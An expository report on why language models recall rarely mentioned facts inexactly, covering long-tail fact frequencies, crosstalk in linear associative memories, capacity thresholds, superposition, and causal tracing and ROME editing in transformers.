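# Rare facts in neural networks: why weakly stored information comes back plausible but inexact

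## What a network stores, and what makes a fact rare

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it can answer many questions about the world without looking anything up. Training stores the information for those answers by adjusting the network's weights, a large set of numbers that all the facts in the model share. The model usually recalls a fact exactly if the training text repeats it often, but if the text states it only a few times, the model tends to give a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the name of a different real city.

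Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) report a typical error in *Head-to-Tail*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, where Josef Kittler received his PhD, and included the title of his thesis on pattern recognition to make clear which Kittler they meant. GPT-4 answered the University of Surrey, but the correct answer is Cambridge. Later models make similar mistakes. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of the first author's dissertation, without web search. GPT-4o placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, though each was plausible for a computer science thesis, and the years were wrong too, since the dissertation dates from 2001. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that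 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still make closed-book errors, more often on obscure facts.

Suppose a database of doctorates holds the same information. Given a query for Kittler, the software searches for the record under his name and copies out the university field, character by character. If there is no such record, it returns nothing. It can return Surrey only if someone entered Surrey. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart remarked in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations* that people tend to expect any memory to work like this, or like a filing cabinet. A language model has no record to find and no empty result to return. It produces every answer, including "I don't know", by the same arithmetic.

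A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its weights alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the task under that name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with an exam for which students have to memorise the material beforehand. In an open-book task, the system can consult documents while it answers. Many chat products now search the web first, so a wrong answer reported from one of them may come from the search and not from the weights.

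### Weights, activations, embeddings and training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result a is the unit's activation. Activations last only while the network processes an input, and the next input produces new ones. The weights stay fixed after training, so anything a model can recall about Kittler in a fresh conversation has to be in the weights.

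Before doing this arithmetic, the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Embeddings are also weights, and training tends to make them similar for tokens that appear in similar contexts. Common words usually have their own token, but the usual tokenizers often break rare names into several fragments, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes. The network then has to represent the person by combining parts that also occur in other names.

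Training itself consists of predicting the next token. The model reads a passage and assigns, at each position, a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the text reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the model gave "Florence" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The training program then works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and shifts the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

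w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program averages over many passages before each step, so one sentence about Dante shares its update with thousands of unrelated tokens. The sentence leaves a small change in a great many weights, which is its trace. Nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as a fact or stores it as a separate record, and the finished model does not contain the text. Developers call this stage of training pretraining, and they follow it with post-training, which turns the predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. *Language Models* (2023), a plain-language guide, notes that models depend heavily on their training data but do not access it exactly.

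### Facts, and which of them are arbitrary

In this report, a fact has three parts: a subject, a relation and a value. In the fact that Dante was born in Florence, Dante is the subject, "born in" is the relation and Florence is the value. Sun and colleagues call the parts subject, predicate and object, following knowledge graphs, which are databases built entirely from such triplets. The form is a simplification. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia text, where the link between two entities can be too involved for a short label, so they treat a fact as a whole proposition that connects a subject and an object. The three-part form is enough for asking how a network stores a value and returns it when prompted.

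Some facts follow from others. A network that has learned to multiply can compute that 17 × 24 is 408, even if that fact never appears in its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts systematic and contrast them with "arbitrary" facts, whose truth a model cannot determine from its training data. This report uses "arbitrary" in a similar sense, to describe a fact that cannot be inferred from other facts. An arbitrary fact may appear in the training text, but the model then has to retain that particular statement, because no rule will regenerate it.

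Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A person's profession, employer and publications don't help narrow down the day, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A network with no usable trace of the birthday can reproduce only the form of the answer, a day and a month.

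Most facts are partly regular, like multiplication, and partly arbitrary, like birthdays. Kittler's thesis has an English title that names a technical field, which makes some universities much more likely than others but doesn't determine which one awarded it. The network needs little extra storage for the part of the answer that such regularities determine, because the same regularities apply to thousands of people. It must store the rest, which is arbitrary, separately for each person.

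### Local and distributed representation

How a network stores anything person by person depends on how it represents people in the first place. In a local representation each item has a unit of its own. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. An invented example with four people and four units shows the difference (1 means that the unit is active):

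| Person | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Boris | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Clara | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| David | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

Removing the second unit from the local scheme erases Boris and leaves the other three untouched. In the distributed scheme, all four patterns remain distinguishable after the same removal, but Anna's and David's now differ in one unit instead of two, as do Boris's and Clara's. The damage is spread across all four patterns and makes them easier to confuse.

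The effects of storing a fact spread in the same way. Suppose training teaches the network to produce "Lisbon" when Anna's pattern is active by strengthening the connections from her active units to the Lisbon output. In the local scheme, this affects only Anna. In the distributed scheme, Boris shares her second unit, so his pattern now somewhat activates the Lisbon output too. If Boris was also born there, or if people who share units are alike in relevant ways, this spillover is useful generalization. If the fact is arbitrary, the spillover can cause an error when the network is asked about Boris. Language models use distributed representations throughout, starting with the embeddings.

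### Why most facts are rare

An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a statement of a given fact, in any wording. A single pass over the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the capital of the United States, which might appear a thousand times in one pass through Wikipedia and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. A fact that the corpus states once gets six exposures if the developers run the corpus six times. A rare fact is one that the training data state only a few times, and a singleton is one that they state exactly once.

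Some subjects are written about far more than others. The usual description is a power law of the kind associated with the linguist George Zipf, in which the item ranked r by frequency appears roughly C/r^a times, where C and a are constants. With a = 1, if the most common fact has a million mentions, the thousandth has a thousand and the millionth has one. Badhe and colleagues take such a law as an approximate description of information in web text generally. The unevenness arises because people write about what others already read about, and each text on a subject leads to more, such as reviews, quotations, encyclopedia entries and copies of those entries. Dante's birthplace is in schoolbooks and travel guides, while an ordinary researcher's doctorate may be on a personal page and in a library catalogue, and nobody has much reason to mention it again.

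The table below uses invented numbers for a corpus that states 10,000 facts.

| Mentions per fact | Facts | Share of facts | Total mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 90,000 | 35.6% |
| 100 | 400 | 4% | 40,000 | 15.8% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 15% | 15,000 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 3.2% |

The most frequently mentioned 1% of facts account for three quarters of all mentions. Four in five facts are mentioned only once, and together they make up about 3% of the training data. Researchers call the many rarely mentioned facts the long tail.

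Measured distributions have the same shape. Sun and colleagues ranked about 7.2 million people in the film database IMDb by popularity and divided the list into three parts with equal total popularity. The first part contains 34,903 people (0.48%), and the last contains 98.31%. The skew depends on the measure, though. For DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, a measure closer to the amount of recorded information puts 83% of entities in the last part.

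Popularity is only a proxy for what a model reads in training. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measure by annotating a training corpus, the English Wikipedia, with the entities that each passage mentions. About 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink pointing to them. Of these, some 993,000 have exactly one, roughly three quarters have ten or fewer, and 13,000, or 0.3%, have more than a thousand. These figures understate mentions, since Wikipedia's style rules recommend linking an entity only the first time it comes up in an article. They also count links to entities, not statements of individual facts, and an entity's mentions are divided among its facts. The corpus may mention a person ten times but give their birthplace only once.

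Counting exposures to a single fact is harder still, and most published counts are estimates. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both a fact's subject and its value, such as Dante and Florence. When they read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten matching documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact. A search for names can also undercount, because it misses sentences that refer to the Buffalo Bills as "the team". Gottesman and colleagues built their annotations to catch such references. Researchers also disagree about what counts as rare. Kandpal and colleagues call a question rare if it has fewer than 100 relevant documents, while Gottesman and colleagues use "rare"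 for facts with one to ten shared passages, so the term does not always mean the same thing in different papers.

Training on a larger or different collection of text would not cure the problem, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora, from Wikipedia to large web crawls, and ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each. The rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding more text of the same kind mostly adds mentions of subjects that are already well covered.

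### One error among several

False output from a language model is commonly called "hallucination", a term that covers more than misremembered facts. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which isn't a failure of memory because the word was in the prompt. Some extrinsic errors aren't failures of memory either. A model may accurately recall a falsehood that its training text repeated often, or give an answer that was correct when training ended but is now out of date.

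Inexact recall of rare facts is a separate problem, in which the training text contained the right value and the question is clear, but the model returns a different value of the same type. How weak is the trace that a handful of exposures leaves in shared weights, and how much of it survives the rest of training? Why does the model return a plausible but wrong university, when a damaged file would produce gibberish and a database would return an empty result? How many more parameters, how much more repetition, or what systems outside the network would it take to get the correct answer, Cambridge, every time?

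## How one set of weights holds many facts

The simplest system that stores many facts in shared weights is a single matrix, a square grid of numbers. It is an associative memory, which returns a value in response to a cue. Teuvo Kohonen described it in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory, as Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. A language model has many matrices with other operations between them, so the exact numbers for one matrix don't carry over to it. But one matrix is simple enough to work through by hand, and it already returns the answers of strongly stored facts in place of weakly stored ones.

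### Storing facts in one matrix

Each fact has two vectors, which are lists of d numbers. The cue e stands for the subject and relation together, such as "Boris, born in", and the answer u stands for the value, such as "Oslo". All the vectors have length 1. The overlap of two vectors is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Identical vectors have an overlap of 1, and orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles, have an overlap of 0.

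To store a fact, the memory forms the outer product u eᵀ, a d-by-d grid whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of u times the b-th number of e. This strengthens the connection between every active input unit and every active output unit. Multiplying the grid by a cue e′ gives u (e·e′), the answer vector scaled by the overlap between e and e′. The original cue has an overlap of 1 with itself, so it returns u at full size.

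To store many facts, the memory adds their grids together, each multiplied by the strength s of its trace:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ eᵢᵀ

W has d² entries however many facts it holds. A new fact changes the existing entries and doesn't make the grid any bigger. Multiplying W by the cue of fact j gives

W eⱼ = sⱼ uⱼ + Σ sᵢ (eᵢ·eⱼ) uᵢ  (sum over all i ≠ j)

The first term is the signal, which is the right answer scaled by the strength of its trace. The second is crosstalk, which contains every other fact's answer, scaled by that fact's strength and by how much its cue overlaps with the current cue. The system then takes the dot product of the output with each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

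The spillover from Anna to Boris in the four-unit example above is crosstalk, and the formula gives its size. Each pattern has two active units and they share one, so after scaling to length 1 they overlap by 0.5. Suppose Anna was born in Lisbon and Boris in Oslo, the two city vectors are orthogonal, and both traces have strength 1. Boris's cue then gives Oslo a score of 1 and Lisbon a score of 0.5, so the memory correctly returns Oslo. If the training text repeats Anna's birthplace until its trace reaches strength 3, Boris's cue still gives Oslo a score of 1 but gives Lisbon 1.5. The memory then returns Lisbon, even though Boris's own trace is as strong as before.

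### Ten thousand facts in a thousand dimensions

With realistic numbers of facts, the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more of them. Suppose d = 1,000 and there are 10,000 facts, each with a random cue and its own random answer. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, so these vectors can't all be orthogonal, but random vectors come close. The overlap between two of them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.032.

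Let every trace have strength 1. The score of the right answer is then 1 plus 9,999 crosstalk terms, each the product of an overlap between cues and an overlap between answers. Such a product has a typical size of 0.032 × 0.032 = 0.001. The terms are positive as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, to about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. For unequal strengths the same calculation gives

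noise in a score ≈ √(Σ sᵢ²) / d

The right answer therefore scores 1 ± 0.1. Each wrong answer scores around 0 with a spread of 0.11, slightly more than 0.1 because its cue also overlaps a little with the one presented. The best of the 9,999 wrong answers reaches about 0.4, so the right answer very probably scores highest for all 10,000 facts.

The memory returns the right answer even though most of its output is crosstalk. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculate that the squared length of the crosstalk is about N/d times that of the signal, where N is the number of stored facts. Here that ratio is 10, so the crosstalk vector is about three times as long as the signal. The crosstalk doesn't point toward any particular answer, so choosing from a fixed list of answers filters most of it out. Older memory models had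 no such list. A Hopfield network has to reproduce a whole stored pattern, and it holds only about 0.14d patterns, or 140 for d = 1,000. *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007), a study of memory networks of that family, describes how interference first shifts the recalled patterns slightly away from the stored ones, and how the network can't retrieve the stored patterns at all beyond a critical load.

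If more repetition in training raises 1,000 of the 10,000 facts from strength 1 to strength 10, the squared strengths add up to 9,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 100 = 109,000, and the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.33.

| Cueing a fact of strength 1 | All facts at strength 1 | 1,000 facts at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right answer | 1 ± 0.10 | 1 ± 0.33 |
| Spread of a rival's score | 0.11 | 0.46 for a frequent rival |
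| Best rival's score | about 0.4 | about 1.5 |
| Result | right answer wins | right answer loses about nine times in ten |

Wrong answers that belong to frequent facts have a larger spread of scores because each score includes that fact's overlap with the cue, multiplied by 10. Among a thousand frequent facts, some will overlap with the rare fact's cue by chance, and the answer to one of these usually scores highest. Frequent facts are still recalled correctly because their right answers score about 10. The system always picks from a list of valid answers, so its errors are answers to other facts, never garbled ones.

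### How training sets the strengths

Nobody sets the strengths in a real network by hand. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure described above, produces weighted sums of outer products when the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, write out the change that one training step makes to W. For each fact i, the step adds a multiple of

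qᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ uⱼ) eᵢᵀ

Here qᵢ is the fact's share of the passages in that step, and pⱼ is the probability the memory currently gives to answer j. The bracket is the prediction error, the right answer minus the mixture of answers the memory predicts. The step strengthens the right answer and weakens each wrong one in proportion to the probability the memory gave it. Once the right answer has a probability near 1, the bracket is close to zero and further exposures add almost nothing.

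At the start, all answers are equally probable, so the first step gives each fact a strength proportional to its frequency, which puts rare facts at a disadvantage. Under the power law described earlier, the frequency of the fact ranked i is proportional to i^−α. The most common fact adds crosstalk of about 1/√d to every other cue. Fact i is stronger than this crosstalk only if i^−α is larger than 1/√d, which means i must be below d^(1/(2α)). Kim and colleagues proved that one step of ordinary gradient descent stores about that many facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is only about ten facts.

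The training method affects how quickly the network learns the rest. Muon, a newer method, rescales each step so that all its independent directions have nearly the same size, which prevents the most common facts from dominating. By the same rough count, one step of Muon stores about 10,000 facts, provided the text used in that step contains them. With more steps, both methods approach the matrix's full capacity. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments that measured the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned items. Under gradient descent, the gap was large in the middle of training and narrowed late, while under Muon it stayed much smaller throughout.

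Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, derived an approximate rule for how a trace grows. Each exposure raises the strength s by γ/(1 + eˢ/M), where γ is the step size and M the number of possible answers. With γ = 1 and M = 1,000, the rule gives these strengths:

| Exposures | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.0 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 |

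Strength at first rises in proportion to the number of exposures, then only with its logarithm. A fact with a thousand times as many exposures is about fourteen times as strong. The strength of 10 in the worked example would take about thirty exposures, so a fact doesn't have to be very common to override a rare one. In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024) also found that the right answer's lead grew logarithmically when the matrix had spare capacity, but uneven frequencies and overlapping cues made the lead oscillate for a while.

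The rule for trace growth assumes little crosstalk. It matched simulations with as many dimensions as facts, but not those with ten times as many facts as dimensions. In a crowded matrix, training strengthens traces, and the subtraction in the bracket also removes whichever wrong answers currently score highest. In principle this can allow a rare fact to be recalled correctly, but the correction for a fact's own cue happens only when that fact appears in training again.

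In the 2023 simulations by Cabannes and colleagues, training with a small step size protected older facts but didn't store a rare one. Increasing the step size stored the rare fact after a single exposure, but risked erasing older facts.

### How many facts fit

The easiest way to avoid crosstalk is to make the cues orthogonal. Every term eᵢ·eⱼ is then zero and recall is exact at any strength, but the matrix can hold only d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that random cues let it hold far more. If d² exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N, the plain sum of outer products almost certainly recalls all N facts. The number of facts can therefore grow roughly in proportion to d², the number of weights, rather than to d. When they trained such matrices and looked for the largest N that still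 gave 99% accuracy, d² grew in proportion to N log N.

In 2026 two groups found the exact threshold. Barnfield and colleagues proved that, as the matrix grows large, some choice of W recalls every fact if d² is above 2N ln N, and no choice does if it is below. They explain the formula with the same noise estimate as in the worked example. Each rival's score has a spread of √N/d, and the highest of N such scores is about √(2 ln N) times that spread. The right answer scores about 1, which equals the highest rival score when d² = 2N ln N. The logarithm appears because the right answer has to outscore the highest of N rivals, not just a typical one.

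In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same threshold by analysing an easier problem in which each cue has a separate set of rival answers. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 facts. The plain sum of outer products needs d² above 8N ln N for the same guarantee, which allows about 13,200 facts. Both formulas are exact only in the limit, and at the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained matrices held somewhat more facts than predicted.

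A better matrix can store more facts because it strengthens only those that need it. In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues store every fact as a plain sum in most of the dimensions, find the few facts whose right answer scores below or barely above its best rival, and use a small reserved block of dimensions to boost only those. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix lifts each right answer just above the score that the best rival is expected to reach, whereas in the plain sum some right answers are far ahead and others are behind. A matrix near its limit can therefore recall everything exactly, but with so little margin that a small disturbance to the cue or the weights could change an answer.

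These thresholds assume that every fact has its own answer. Many real facts share a few answers, and Nichani and colleagues note that a single matrix may then hold as few as d facts. Suppose the 10,000 facts in the worked example have only ten possible answers, such as the decade in which a person was born. Each answer's score now includes the overlaps of about a thousand cues, which add up to noise of √1,000 × 0.032, or about 1.0. This noise is as large as the signal, so the right answer scores highest only about one time in three. The ten scores depend on only ten lists of 1,000 numbers, so most of the million weights don't help tell the answers apart.

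A matrix that holds more facts than the limit for exact recall can still rank the right answers near the top. For d = 1,000, a formula from Barnfield and colleagues gives about 123,000 facts, well over twice that limit, if each right answer only has to be in the top 1% of candidates, and about 246,000 if it only has to be in the top 10%. These figures apply to all but a vanishing share of the facts. An overfull matrix can therefore rule out most wrong answers even when it fails to pick the right one, and later layers of a network could use the resulting shortlist.

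A network can answer more questions correctly if it leaves some facts out entirely. Cabannes and colleagues compared ways of setting the strengths of stored facts when there are few possible answers, weighting each error by how often its question comes up. The best scheme stored roughly the d most frequent facts at equal strength and ignored the rest. When the frequency of the i-th most common fact was proportional to 1/i², increasing d sixteenfold cut the error about sixteenfold under this scheme, but only by half when strengths were proportional to frequency. Training that minimises average error also favours leaving out rare facts, because a rare fact takes up as much room as a common one and improves the average much less.

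### More features than dimensions

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite orthogonal. Nichani and colleagues describe their matrix as a superposition of outer products because it holds far more than d of them. The term is more often used for activations, where a feature may be anything the network detects, such as a dog's head in a photograph.

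Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains the best-known experiment, in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress many artificial features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. A network that could also set negative values to zero did the same if most features were active most of the time. When features were rarely active, it stored more features than it had hidden units. For example, two features might share one dimension, each taking up half of it.

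Rarity reduces interference between features because they interfere only when active together, which seldom happens if each is usually off. Rarity doesn't reduce interference between facts stored in a weight matrix W, because each fact adds crosstalk to every cue that isn't orthogonal to its own cue, no matter how rarely that fact is queried.

### What sharing gains, and where it fails

Despite the crosstalk, Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that sharing units can make a network much more precise. They considered a feature described by several numbers, such as the position and orientation of an edge. In the local scheme, each unit covers its own small box in the space of possible features. A million units covering a six-dimensional space can distinguish only ten values along each dimension, because 10⁶ is a million. Distinguishing twenty would take 64 million units.

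In their alternative, coarse coding, each of n units responds to any feature within a large zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. No single unit says much about the feature, but the combination of active units pins it down. As a feature moves along a line through the space, the combination changes whenever the feature enters or leaves a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre is within a distance r of it. The number of such zones is proportional to n and to the cross-section of a cylinder of radius r around the line, so

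accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1)

Doubling the number of units doubles the accuracy. In six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's receptive field multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32, so the code as a whole becomes more precise when each unit is less specific.

The chapter also describes the limits of coarse coding. The zones must be small compared with the whole space, and only a few features can be present at once, or their patterns become hard to tell apart. The more serious limit for facts is that two nearby features activate almost the same units, so if each active unit adds its own effect to the next layer, the two features have almost the same effects. Coarse coding is therefore generally useful only if the effect a feature should have is the average of the effects its neighbours should have. In spatial tasks this is nearly always true at a fine enough scale, since an edge one millimetre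 to the left needs nearly the same response. But an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday isn't the average of the birthdays of similar people.

A network can still store arbitrary facts in shared units. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 words, given as letter strings, to random sets of meaning features. The link ran through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 tests with one intermediate unit missing, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

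They also calculated how far such sharing could go if a meaning feature switched on only when every active intermediate unit supported it. Suppose each meaning uses 1% of the features, each word activates 100 intermediate units and each unit serves 200 words. The network then needs only half as many intermediate units as words, and the chance of switching on a given wrong feature is about 5 in ten million. The network can therefore store arbitrary facts under the averaging condition, but it can't infer them from similar items and has to use patterns that keep those items apart.

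### Generalization and interference

Further training can correct the spillover between similar items. In the chapter's example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also gives a higher probability to gorillas liking them, because gorillas have a similar pattern. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, training weakens the connections from the part of the pattern that all apes share. The liking for onions becomes attached mainly to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. For this to work, the patterns need both a shared part and an individual part.

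The matrix memory gives a numerical example of this. Suppose that any two apes overlap by 0.5, and that a score of 1 means "likes onions" while 0 means no reason to think so. After the network learns only that chimpanzees like onions, gorillas score 0.5. To score chimpanzees at 1 and both gibbons and orangutans at 0 with the smallest possible weights, the network needs a trace of strength 1.5 for chimpanzees and −0.5 for each of the others. Gorillas then score 0.25. If all three species had liked onions, the network would have needed a trace of only 0.5 for each, and gorillas would have scored 0.75. In this example, facts that agree need only weak traces and support a guess about a new case, while an exception needs a trace three times as strong, plus negative traces for the other two species.

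When the facts are unrelated, Hinton and colleagues call this spillover "interference", but it comes from the same term in the formula, sᵢ (eᵢ·eⱼ) uᵢ, that produces useful generalization. Nothing in that term indicates whether fact i should influence fact j. If the example used three similar people and their birthdays instead of three apes and onions, every fact would be an exception. Each date would need a trace of 1.5 for its own person and −0.5 for each of the other two. A fourth similar person whose birthday the network never learned would score 0.25 on each of the three dates.

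A network can reduce this interference by making similar cues less similar before it stores anything. The two-layer memory that Nichani and colleagues analyse does this with a layer of m hidden units, which in effect raises each overlap to a power. For example, cubing an overlap of 0.5 reduces it to 0.125. The memory's capacity still grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which now scales with m × d instead of d². But the same example with three known subjects and one new one shows that the change reduces useful generalization along with interference.

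| Overlap between similar subjects | Trace needed for an exception | Score of a new subject when the three known ones agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without overlap, each birthday needs only its own trace, and no other fact can disturb it. But the network then learns nothing about gorillas from the other three apes, and a single matrix can hold only d facts.

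## Where facts sit in a trained transformer

Most large language models are transformers, networks in which dozens of layers, each with several matrices, work one after another. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the prompt and updates all the vectors layer by layer. Each layer adds two terms to the vector x at a given position:

x ← x + a + m

The attention term a brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward term m depends only on the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the prompt's final token into probabilities for the next token.

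*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Early layers combine "Beats" and "Music" in the vector at "Music", the first position where the whole name is available, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers then add information about the company to that vector, most of it irrelevant to the question. Meanwhile, the vector at the final token, "by", takes in the relation from the preceding words. In the upper layers, attention at "by" extracts the owner from the "Music" vector and copies it there.

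This account comes from experiments on a few models, mostly with facts that those models already recalled correctly.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

A feed-forward layer has a set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers. Each unit i has a list of incoming weights kᵢ, its key, and a list of outgoing weights vᵢ, its value. The output of the layer is

m = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

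where f is each unit's fixed function. Apart from f, this is the associative memory of the last section, with keys as cues and values as answers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out the resemblance and conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the text, while its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

That reading is close to a local representation, with one unit for each pattern or small set of patterns. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a distributed representation, treating the layer's whole outgoing matrix as a Kohonen memory in which the cue is the pattern of activity over all the hidden units. The difference affects how many facts the network can store. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million hidden units and 175 billion parameters, so a scheme with one unit per fact would use some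 25,000 weights for each fact.

Some researchers still defend the unit-by-unit reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the layer's units with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split activations into more meaningful parts. But a unit can have a recognisable topic without storing any particular fact about it.

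### Tracing an answer through the layers

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where a transformer stores facts. The method runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, they leave everything unchanged and save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the saved activation at a single token position and layer. If the right answer becomes more probable again, that activation carried information about it.

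The experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

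Geva and colleagues studied how information gets from the subject of a prompt to the answer in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. They stopped the final token from attending to chosen positions over several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

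They also converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the top words for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, with common words excluded. When the ranking came from the average embedding of the name's tokens instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers in a row cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

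The right answer isn't usually at the top of this ranking. Its average rank was about 1,000 just before attention extracted it. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token of the attention term in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward term. Each attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads. In 30% of the GPT-2 extractions, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention stores some facts as well as moving them. These links were spread over 150 heads.

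*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the same answer, for instance when a model has to name the country of the Colosseum. No single mechanism has to be strong enough on its own, because their contributions to the correct answer add up. The signal adds up the same way in the matrix memory, but in a transformer it comes from many places in the network.

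### Storage and editing

Meng and colleagues tested their account by writing new facts into one feed-forward matrix with a method they named ROME. To attach a new value v to a cue k, it changes the matrix to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This adds one outer product to W. The factor v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one, like the error term in training. C measures how strongly the cues in a sample of Wikipedia text overlap, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the new entry away from directions that are common among other cues, which limits crosstalk. On a benchmark of 10,000 statements, the method raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the target answers from 22.2% to 99.8%.

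The result shows that a feed-forward matrix can work as an associative memory, but not that the original fact was in the matrix that ROME changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined this using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4–9, where the usual methods make their edits. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. But the correlation between edit success and tracing results was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

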